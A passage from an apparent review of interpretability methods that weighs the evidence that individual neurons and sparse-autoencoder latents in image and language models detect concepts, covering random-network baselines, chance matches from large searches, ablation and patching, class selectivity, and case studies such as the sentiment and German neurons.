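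An ordinary network would not contain such a circuit by accident, but it could still process computed images differently from photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues computed images for the output units of an unmodified InceptionV1. They compared the activations these images caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The computed images' scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

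Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images seems too strong. A computed image with strange colours and textures would probably cause unusual activations in early layers, although low similarity in the layers that respond to parts of objects is harder to explain this way. The test also used output units, so it is weak evidence about visualizations of an early unit such as a curve neuron, where the image passes through only a few layers.

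Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on predicting a unit's activation. Suppose you know which images give the unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If the unit could be part of any neural network, no method can guarantee a smaller error on a new image than always guessing halfway between the two. No method can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the new activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. The units that training actually produces could be much more predictable, since the proof only rules out guarantees that hold for any network. They recommend using feature visualization to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining it with other methods.

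### Apparent meaning in untrained networks

If a test picks out features that a network has learned, an untrained network should fail it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a dictionary of latents, each with its own activation, much like a neuron. There can be tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually get a language model to describe them. The model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description. It then uses the description to judge whether marked words in a set of passages activated the latent. The description gets a high score if these judgements are accurate.

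Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the latents scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially when the models were large. Scores fell to about chance in a control condition where every occurrence of a word entered the model as a fresh set of random numbers.

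The control suggests that a latent can respond across contexts by tracking a word rather than a concept. A model with random weights normally still gives a word the same starting vector every time it appears, and its layers pass that information along, so an SAE can find a latent that fires for that word. One latent from an untrained model fired on the word "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. Its activation stayed between 13.0 and 13.2 in all three, although the model had learned nothing about coaches or shoes. The latent responds to a string of letters, so it would fail the test that uses one word with two meanings, such as "bark".

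Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each latent in trained and random models. In trained models, latents in later layers tended to fire on a wider range of words, and some of these latents still matched their descriptions well. In random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few words. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't show that the SAE has found something the model learned, not that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

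Other comparisons broadly support this more limited claim. *SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs from the trained and random versions of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The descriptions scored only slightly higher for the trained model, but its SAEs did much better on most tests that used labelled concepts and worse on one. The comparison is hard to interpret because the models themselves differ. A classifier that used the models' activations without an SAE was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, which shows that even an untrained network preserves a lot of information about a text.

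*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the two kinds of model do differ in how strongly each latent before a computation affects each latent after it. Far fewer of these effects were substantial in trained models. Unlike a description score, which reflects only how easy it is to describe when a latent fires, this measure concerns what the model computes.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs on ordinary language models but kept some of each SAE's weights at or near their random starting values. The descriptions of these SAEs' latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. So an SAE can produce latents that are easy to describe even when it has little freedom to learn which ones to use.

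### Searching until a unit fits

A large enough search will find convincing units even in noise. Suppose a researcher has ten images with dogs and ten without, and ranks them by how strongly they activate a unit. If the unit's activations have nothing to do with dogs, every set of ten images is equally likely to rank highest. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten images from 20, so the chance that such a unit ranks all ten dog images first is 1 in 184,756.

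That would be strong evidence if the researcher had tested only one unit. But among 500,000 independent meaningless units, about 2.7 would separate the dogs perfectly by chance, and there is a 93% chance of finding at least one. If the researcher searched for 100 different concepts with 20 new images for each, they would find about 270 perfect matches by chance. Units in a real network are not independent, which makes the matches more likely to occur in groups but doesn't change their average number.

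The solution is to retest the units that passed on new images. About 2.7 units are expected to pass the first test by luck, and the chance that any of them would also separate ten new dog images from ten other new images is about 1 in 68,000. Using 20 images of each kind from the start would also work, since a unit's chance of ranking them perfectly would then be about 1 in 138 billion.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the latents that best predicted the labels of various datasets, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Some made sense. For a dataset about whether historical figures were male, one of the top latents fired on references to women. Others seemed unrelated to their dataset's subject. A search over so many latents could turn up such matches by chance, but the latents could also be responding to a real cue in the data that nobody had noticed.

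Testing the neuron on new images of the same kind would rule out chance but not a hidden cue. If the dogs in both sets of images are on lawns, a neuron that responds to grass will pass both tests.

### How much a passed test is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a passed test should increase our confidence in a label. Suppose 1,000 units look like dog detectors, but only 50 (5%) are. The other 950 respond to something that often appears with dogs, such as grass. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

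The researcher first tests the units on varied photographs of dogs, most of which still contain the cue. True detectors pass 90% of the time and cue-followers 30%. In a second version of the test, the researcher chooses contexts that separate dogs from the cue, so cue-followers pass only 1% of the time.

| Test | True detectors that pass | Cue-followers that pass | Chance that a unit that passes is a true detector |
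|---|---|---|---|
| Varied contexts that keep the cue | 45 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 45/330 = 14% |
| Contexts that break the cue | 45 of 50 | 9.5 of 950 | 45/54.5 = 83% |

True detectors do equally well on both tests. The tests differ only in how often the wrong units pass, and a researcher who reports only that a unit responded in 90% of contexts leaves out that more important number.

Repeating the weaker test does not necessarily help. The results of three such tests probably wouldn't be independent, because a unit that passed the first test by responding to grass will respond to the grass in the next two as well. Passing all three would then leave the probability close to 14%. If the results were independent, it would rise to 59%.

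The result also depends on the starting probability, and 5% is high for a unit that someone found by searching a whole network. If only one candidate in 10,000 is a true detector, a unit that passes even the stricter test has less than a 1% chance of being one.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher has thought of all the alternatives. Suppose that, of the 1,000 units, 50 detect dogs, 50 respond to any dog-like animal and 900 respond to grass. Changing the background rules out nearly all the grass units, but the units that respond to dog-like animals pass as often as the dog detectors. About 45 of each would pass, along with nine grass units, so a unit that passes has about a 45% chance of being a dog detector. Testing with pictures of wolves and foxes would raise this figure much more than testing with more backgrounds, which could only rule out the remaining grass units.

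## Do image networks use the neurons that look meaningful?

A neuron's label can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the neuron. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and see whether the output changes.

### From correlation to intervention

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using a "causal ladder" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a network classifies photographs of rooms, and one of its units fires for beds. The ladder has three rungs:

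- Association: does the unit tend to fire when the network answers "bedroom"?
- Intervention: if a researcher changes the unit's activation, does the network answer "bedroom" more or less often?
- Counterfactual: the network called this particular photograph a bedroom. Would it have done so if the unit had been silent?

A unit's association with a concept can't establish that the network uses the unit, because the photograph causes both the activation and the network's answer. A photograph of a bed activates the bed unit, but it also activates units for pillows and bedside lamps, and those may produce the answer without the bed unit. More photographs of bedrooms don't solve this, because each one also activates the other units.

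Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify in practice. That seems too pessimistic for a single unit in an image classifier. The classifier normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, so a researcher can silence the unit and run the image again. It is harder to decide what activation counts as "silent" and whether later units should be free to react to the change. The answer for one image also may not hold for others.

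In a pilot study of 50 papers on the inner workings of models, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of 186 claims were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported. That estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

### Removing a unit and forcing it on

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the image. The simplest choice is zero, and another is the unit's average activation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Fixing units at their average did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero.

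Replacing a unit's activation with its average can do more damage than setting it to zero. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest, so that its average is 0.5. Setting it to zero changes the activation on only 5% of images, while setting it to 0.5 changes it on every image, to a value the unit never normally has. The damage from an ablation can therefore reflect the unusual replacement value as well as the loss of information.

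Activation patching avoids some of this problem by taking the replacement value from another image. A researcher could run the network on a photograph of a bedroom and on a copy with the bed edited out, then insert the bed unit's activation from the edited copy into the run on the original. If the network no longer classifies the photograph as a bedroom, its classification depended on the unit's response to the bed. The researcher could also insert the unit's activation from the original into the run on the edited copy.

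Removing a neuron's response tests whether it is necessary for the network's answer, given everything else in the network, while adding the response when the concept isn't in the image tests whether it is sufficient to produce that answer. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both, because an intervention that changes the output shows only one way to change it, and intervening on other units may work equally well.

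Forcing a unit on can also exaggerate its role. If a unit's activation never exceeds 10 on real photographs, the effect of setting it to 100 is weak evidence of what the unit normally does. A fairer test uses activations that real images produce.

Either kind of intervention can appear to confirm a wrong label. Suppose a network recognises dogs partly by the grass around them, and a researcher has labelled its grass unit "dog". Removing the unit will make the network worse at recognising dogs, just as the label predicts. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to test photographs of dogs indoors separately, where removing a grass unit should make little difference.

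### When two units do the same job

An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret, because another unit may carry the same information. Suppose units *a*, *b* and *c* each have an activation of 1 when the image contains a dog and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the larger of *a* and *b*, and *c* has an outgoing weight of zero. Ablating any one of the three units leaves the output unchanged, although *a* and *b* contribute to it and *c* does not.

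| Intervention | Output with a dog | Output without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Remove *a* only | 1 | 0 |
| Remove *b* only | 1 | 0 |
| Remove *c* only | 1 | 0 |
| Remove *a* and *b* | 0 | 0 |
| Force *a* or *b* on | 1 | 1 |
| Force *c* on | 1 | 0 |

The network computes its output from *a* and *b*, but removing any one of the units changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses none of them. The counterfactual question is misleading in the same way, because the output for a particular dog photograph would have been the same without *a*. Removing *a* and *b* together, or forcing either of them on, reveals their role.

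This only works if the researcher knows which units to remove together. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 possible pairs and more than 22 million groups of three, so researchers usually rank the units and remove the highest-ranked ones.

Some training methods encourage this kind of redundancy. Dropout silences a random selection of units at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could withstand this by copying the same information to several places. In language models, later layers sometimes compensate for a removed component, which also hides the component's role.

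### Do class-selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues originally wanted to know why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. They removed more and more units and measured how quickly accuracy fell. It fell faster in networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, than in networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

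If good networks rely less on individual units, the units that respond mainly to one class might not be especially important. To test this, Morcos and colleagues scored each unit's selectivity for its preferred class by dividing the difference between two average activations by their sum, a measure Gale and colleagues later used on AlexNet. They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images increased.

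In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 1 would mean that the more selective of two units always did more damage. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units mattered no more than the others. The results were similar for mutual information, a measure that also counts the information a unit carries about several classes.

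The correlation of −0.428 partly reflects differences between layers. Selectivity increases with depth, while removing units from early layers does more damage, so combining the layers would produce some negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Still, if selective units were especially important, one would expect to see it in the later layers.

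Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them could be misleading. They also noted that the result might not apply to units that respond to a feature, because they had measured selectivity only for classes.

### Damage that the average hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) agreed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They studied AlexNet and an 18-layer network, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places, a set of photographs showing 365 kinds of scene.

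One unit in the Places version of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class.

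The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage, even if the removed unit doesn't matter. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit changed whether the network was right on ten images in each class, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, the worst class would usually lose 4 or 5 points by chance. Losses of 23 and 50 points are much too large to explain this way, and they fell on classes that made sense.

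Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a single unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction typically did. This is good evidence that individual units are special in these networks. In BERT, by contrast, annotators found apparent patterns in random directions just as often as in the sentence-level coordinates.

By this measure, selectivity predicted importance, since the more selective a unit was, the more accuracy its worst-affected class tended to lose. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy, using only how well each unit matched a list of visual concepts. They trained it on units from three networks and tested it on two others, where it was right for 38.7% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

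The two papers are compatible, since selective units may matter little on average but a great deal for a few classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

How much a network depends on a single unit also varies with training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the layer containing the bed unit, removing a single unit did much less damage to the worst-affected classes, and far fewer units matched a concept. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower, so the network had apparently spread the same kind of information across more units.

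### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had learned to work with. It can't show whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the quantity that training minimises to

classification error − α × average class selectivity

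A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of zero leaves training unchanged. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. They did not apply the penalty or reward to the output layer, because its units have to be class-selective.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the unmodified network. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting tested, to about 25% at α = 5. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

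A network might satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each network for the most selective combinations they could find. Stronger penalties generally lowered this maximum selectivity too, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks could still have separated the classes there using combinations of units, even though the individual units had become less selective.

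The results show convincingly that image networks can do well without strongly class-selective units, but not that an ordinary network doesn't use the ones it has. A network trained under the penalty learns a different solution. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit can be essential for recognising youth hostels in one network even if another network recognises them without one.

Selective units may also be useful during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important in the first few passes through the training data. It also describes follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos, who found that encouraging selectivity made networks more resistant to deliberately misleading changes to images, while discouraging it made them more resistant to natural changes. So test accuracy on ordinary images measures only part of selectivity's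 effect.

### A class is not the same as a concept

Selectivity for a class can be a poor guide to whether a unit responds to a concept, because a class is one of the labels a network can output and a concept can be anything people recognise in an image. For example, "bed" was not one of the 365 classes in Places. A perfect bed detector would respond to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, so it would not be selective for any one class.

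The difference is easy to calculate for CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle. Its average on its preferred class is 10. Its average over the other nine classes, five of which are animals, is about 5.6. The class selectivity score is (10 − 5.6)/(10 + 5.6), or about 0.29, although the unit detects animals perfectly.

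A unit that detects something equally common in every class would score 0. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 would probably have low scores too, because many kinds of object have curved edges. Yet later units use them to detect circles and spirals. Morcos and colleagues' finding that class-selective units are not especially important is therefore weak evidence about units like these. Among units that detect the orientation of edges, the more selective ones may even be more important. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing the units most selective for orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

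Their training experiment gives a little more evidence about concepts. The unmodified CIFAR-10 network had an average selectivity of 0.22, which is consistent with many units like the animal detector. When the average was reduced twentyfold, to about 0.01, most units could no longer have been clean detectors of anything common in some classes and rare in others, but the network still classified nearly as well.

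### Matching units to concepts in scenes

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured the match between units and concepts directly. Several of the researchers had also worked on Zhou and colleagues' paper. They studied VGG-16, a classifier trained on the Places scenes, and gave each unit a label as follows:

1. Set the unit's threshold so that it fires at 1% of all positions across the images.
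2. Use a separate network, trained to outline objects, to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears in the same images.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the unit fires and the concept is present by the area where at least one of these is true. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided it is at least 4%.

In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, this produced labels for 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The 4% minimum is lenient. If a concept and a unit's firing region cover equal areas of the images, an IoU of 4% means only about 8% of the firing region lies on the concept. However, the network that outlined the objects was inaccurate, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects, so some of the apparent mismatch comes from its errors.

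Bau and colleagues checked one unit's label, "airplane", on ImageNet photographs that the classifier had not trained on. The unit had an IoU of 9%. A simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups (guessing would give 50%). That is impressive for a network that never received airplane labels. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so if the unit were right 85.6% of the time on both groups, only about 1% of the ImageNet photographs above the threshold would show an airplane.

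They then removed each unit in the layer by setting it to zero, and measured how well the network could still distinguish each kind of scene from the others. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal did the most damage were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. The table shows the effect of removing units in groups. Guessing would give 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second.

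| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Together, the 20 units were necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient, since the network lost little of this ability when only they remained. The pattern held across the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so the result does not come from choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

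This is strong evidence that the network depends on a small group of units for each scene, but weaker evidence that it depends on them because they detect snow or mountains. The researchers chose the units because removing them hurt the network's performance, and then looked at their labels. Snow and mountains make sense for a ski resort, but people might also have found "sky" or "person" sensible. The snow unit could also be responding to any large white area. One could test this by removing the unit and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising ski resorts in summer, when there is no snow.

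In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticise the field for relying on intuitions like these without testing them. They recommend stating a specific hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For example, before removing a unit labelled "snow", a researcher could write down which scenes the network should recognise less accurately without it and which should be unaffected.

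### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau and colleagues come closer to this in their experiments with image generators, because they chose units by label and then tested whether changing them had the effect the label implied. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random numbers into realistic images. A "tree unit" in a generator is one whose activation coincides with where trees later appear. It can't be detecting trees in the image, since it is active before the image exists.

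In a GAN trained on photographs of churches, the researchers removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Across 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The images remained about as realistic, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees would have covered. The buildings otherwise stayed the same, so the removal probably did not just damage the images in general. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees.

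A GAN trained on kitchens also showed signs of redundancy. One unit matched windows, and the unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated image would contain a large window. But the network often generated large windows when this unit was inactive.

For the opposite test, Bau and colleagues took the 20 units that best matched doors in the church GAN and forced them on at chosen locations. They set each unit to its firing threshold, which it normally reaches or exceeds at 1% of positions, so the effect was not due to an extreme value. The network drew doors in a size and style that suited the building. It added them most readily where there had been a window, and almost never in the sky or on a tree.

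The door units are therefore sufficient to produce a door in some contexts but not in others. Tests of invariance look for a different kind of dependence on context. Here the units had the same activation in every location, but later layers used it differently depending on what surrounded it. A researcher who had forced the units on only in the sky would have wrongly concluded that they had nothing to do with doors.

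These results are about groups of 20 units, so they don't show that any single unit is a door unit. They also concern generators, whose purpose is to draw objects such as doors. A classifier may contain a good door detector and hardly use it, because doors appear in so many kinds of scene.

### Ten selective neurons in CLIP

A more recent study combined measurements of selectivity and causal influence for the same neurons. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, examined ten neurons in CLIP's image network, in a layer of 2,560. The work is a master's thesis from the laboratory of Gabriel Kreiman, who had earlier written with Quian Quiroga about how sparsely the brain represents concepts. Each neuron received four scores between 0 and 1, and their average is called InterpScore:

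- Selectivity estimates the chance that a picture of the neuron's concept activates it more than another picture does.
- Causality measures how far CLIP's final output, a list of 640 numbers, moves when the researcher sets the neuron to zero or doubles its activation.
- Robustness compares the neuron's activation on clean pictures with its activation after adding noise, shuffling parts of the picture or making small misleading changes. It includes only altered pictures in which people could still recognise the concept.
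- Human consistency is the share of strongly activating pictures, including computed ones, in which people recognised the concept.

The table shows five of the ten neurons.

| Neuron | Selectivity | Causality | Robustness | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 |
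| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 |

All ten neurons separated their concept almost perfectly from other pictures, with selectivity scores of at least 0.999, partly because Bocini chose neurons that were already highly selective. But some affected the output much more than others. Their causality scores differed by a factor of almost four. When converted back to the original measurements, the lowest and highest scores correspond to average shifts of about 9% and 37% of the output's length.

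The robustness scores are surprisingly low. A score of 0.040 means the puppy neuron's average activation changed drastically when the pictures were altered, even though people could still see the puppies. A neuron can therefore be almost perfectly selective on clean photographs and still fail a fairly simple test of invariance.

Some of the thesis's other conclusions are less reliable. It describes the Arabic neuron as having "zero causality", but its causality score of 0.207 is the fourth highest of the ten. The thesis reports a rank correlation of −0.76 between causality and robustness, but the published scores give about 0.02. It also claims that the average of the first three scores predicts human consistency better than selectivity does. With only ten neurons, the reported correlation of 0.33 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), and the published scores give only about 0.09.

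The causality score measures how far the output moves, but not in which direction. Removing the mushroom neuron could shift the output by 9% without making CLIP any worse at matching pictures of mushrooms with the word "mushroom". A more informative test would measure how much that matching changes and compare it with the change for unrelated words. It would also remove neurons chosen at random, because without that baseline it is hard to tell whether 9% is a small effect or 37% a large one.

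## Do language models use the neurons that look meaningful?

Language models predict the next piece of a text, so researchers can test a neuron by changing its activation and measuring how much worse the predictions get. This requires only text, not labelled images or outlines of objects. Yet the best-known neuron in an early language model attracted attention because it classified reviews so well, and a later test of its importance did not alter the language model itself.

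### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model with 4,096 units to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews one character at a time. They gave the model no information about which reviews were favourable. They then trained a simple classifier to separate positive from negative reviews using the units' final values, and found that the classifier relied mostly on a single unit.

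On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified sentiment correctly 92.30% of the time, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. The unit also still tracked sentiment when the subject changed from products to films.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" tested the sentiment unit's influence by fixing its value at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At 1, the model praised a hammock and some trousers. At −1, it mostly complained, though one sample began "Great little item." This intervention, called steering, is evidence that the unit can influence what the model writes. But the paper includes only ten samples and no success rate, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

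In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained new classifiers on the same model's units, with and without the sentiment neuron. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
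| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the neuron lowered performance by less than one percentage point on three collections and not at all on the other, so the remaining units contained nearly all the same information about sentiment. On the Stanford sentences, most random sets of 100 units outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. Radford and colleagues had shown that the other units add little to the sentiment neuron, but those units could still contain a great deal of information about sentiment.

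However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the inputs of a classifier that they then retrained, not from the running language model. Leavitt and Morcos overstate the result when they cite it as showing that ablating the neuron has little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. The table could look the same even if the language model relied entirely on the sentiment neuron when writing, because the classifier could read the same information from units that the model hardly uses. The steering samples are weak evidence, but they are the only evidence here about the model's own use of the neuron.

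Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own copy of the model and found a similar neuron with the sign reversed, so the neuron was not a fluke of one training run. But they found that the way Radford and colleagues read the units was sensitive to added words. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.8% to 52.2%. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten cut accuracy to 50.3%.

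The classifier reads the units after the last character, when recent words have the most influence. Averaging each unit over the whole text made the classifier robust to the added words but less accurate on the shorter reviews. Radford and colleagues had described the sentiment neuron as an estimate of local sentiment that changes as the model reads. Reacting to a final "Wonderful" is correct if the concept is "the passage just read is positive", and is an error only if the concept is the reviewer's overall opinion.

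### Neurons for French, German and Go

Later researchers intervened on the language model itself. Most modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and the neurons are in the layers between them. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which all later layers take as input.

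In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, for single neurons that predict a property of a text. They found neurons that respond to French, to US patent documents and to code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, many of which use the same keyword, so the difference must come from the surrounding code.

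Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the models used such neurons by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring the change in loss. The loss at one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over many tokens. With natural logarithms, an average loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. If the loss rises by 8%, to 2.16, that probability falls to 11.5%.

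In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so we would expect removing one neuron to affect the largest model less. In both models, the percentage increase in loss was roughly 1,000 times the neuron's share of all the neurons. The largest model may use several neurons to process French, or its later layers may compensate for the missing one, and the ablation can't distinguish these possibilities.

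Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have proved that each neuron responds to only one thing. The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments, where programmers write notes in ordinary language. They also warn that a neuron could respond to something so rare that random samples would miss it. One neuron that looked like an excellent detector of scientific paper titles also fired on section headings, which made up more than half of the tokens that activated it.

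### What the German neuron does

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies one neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model in more detail. The neuron separates German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.) The test included only German and English, so the score doesn't show how the neuron responds to other languages, such as Dutch.

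The researchers removed the neuron's information by fixing its activation at its average on English text. The loss on German text rose by more than 10%. Some of that increase may come from the replacement value itself, because later layers normally receive that value when the text is English.

To find out how the neuron affects the prediction, Quirke and colleagues separated its direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers:

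1. They ran the model normally on German text and recorded the activations of every layer after the neuron's own.
2. They ran it again with the German neuron ablated, but put the recorded activations back into the later layers.
3. Those layers then behaved as if the neuron were intact, so any increase in loss had to come from its direct contribution to the output.
4. To measure the indirect effect, they did the reverse. They recorded the later activations with the neuron ablated and inserted them into a run in which the neuron was intact.

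Both effects were large. The neuron's direct connections to the output raise the probability of common German tokens and leave common English ones almost unchanged. Its indirect effect comes partly from neurons in later layers that detect particular German sequences and predict what comes next. These later neurons respond only when the German neuron is active.

Removing the German neuron eventually more than doubled the loss on a set of German three-token sequences. Quirke and colleagues had selected these sequences because the model's predictions depended on the neuron, so the figure doesn't apply to German in general. The dependence persisted when they placed the sequences after random common German tokens. The label "German" accurately describes what the neuron responds to, but a reader couldn't tell from the label alone that the neuron acts as a switch for other neurons.

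The neuron detected German before the model made much use of it. At the 13th training checkpoint, the neuron had an F1 score of 0.9. Yet at the 20th, removing it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with over 10% at the 100th. Someone who tested only the neuron's responses would have found a good German detector at both of these later checkpoints.

In total, 229 neurons reached an F1 score above 0.85 at some point during training. Most soon lost this ability, and for most, removing the neuron on its own had no noticeable effect on the loss. These neurons show that responses can match a human concept without having any detectable use, although this test can miss information that several neurons share.

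The model had also learned to predict the selected German sequences before it began to depend on the German neuron for them, and its predictions barely improved afterwards. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the switch keeps the later neurons from firing on text in other languages that partly resembles a German sequence, but they haven't confirmed this. The ablation shows that the finished model depends on the neuron, not that a model needs such a neuron to predict German well. Leavitt and Morcos reached a similar conclusion by training image networks to avoid class-selective units.

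### A neuron for British spelling

Researchers usually find neurons that look meaningful by running a model on a large collection of text, so they can be misled by the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) instead used the model's weights and one short text to find neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

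An attention layer contains several heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. The weight on each token is its score divided by the sum of all the tokens' scores. Normally one can't know that sum without running the model, but Gibson argues that it stays fairly stable for heads that spread their attention widely and whose scores depend little on what each token is. Six heads in the first layer fit this description well enough.

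Gibson measured the sums once, on a "calibration text", and then treated them as constants. With the current token also fixed as "the", the six heads' combined input to neuron *j* becomes approximately

Σ *pᵢ* · *c*(*j*, *xᵢ*)

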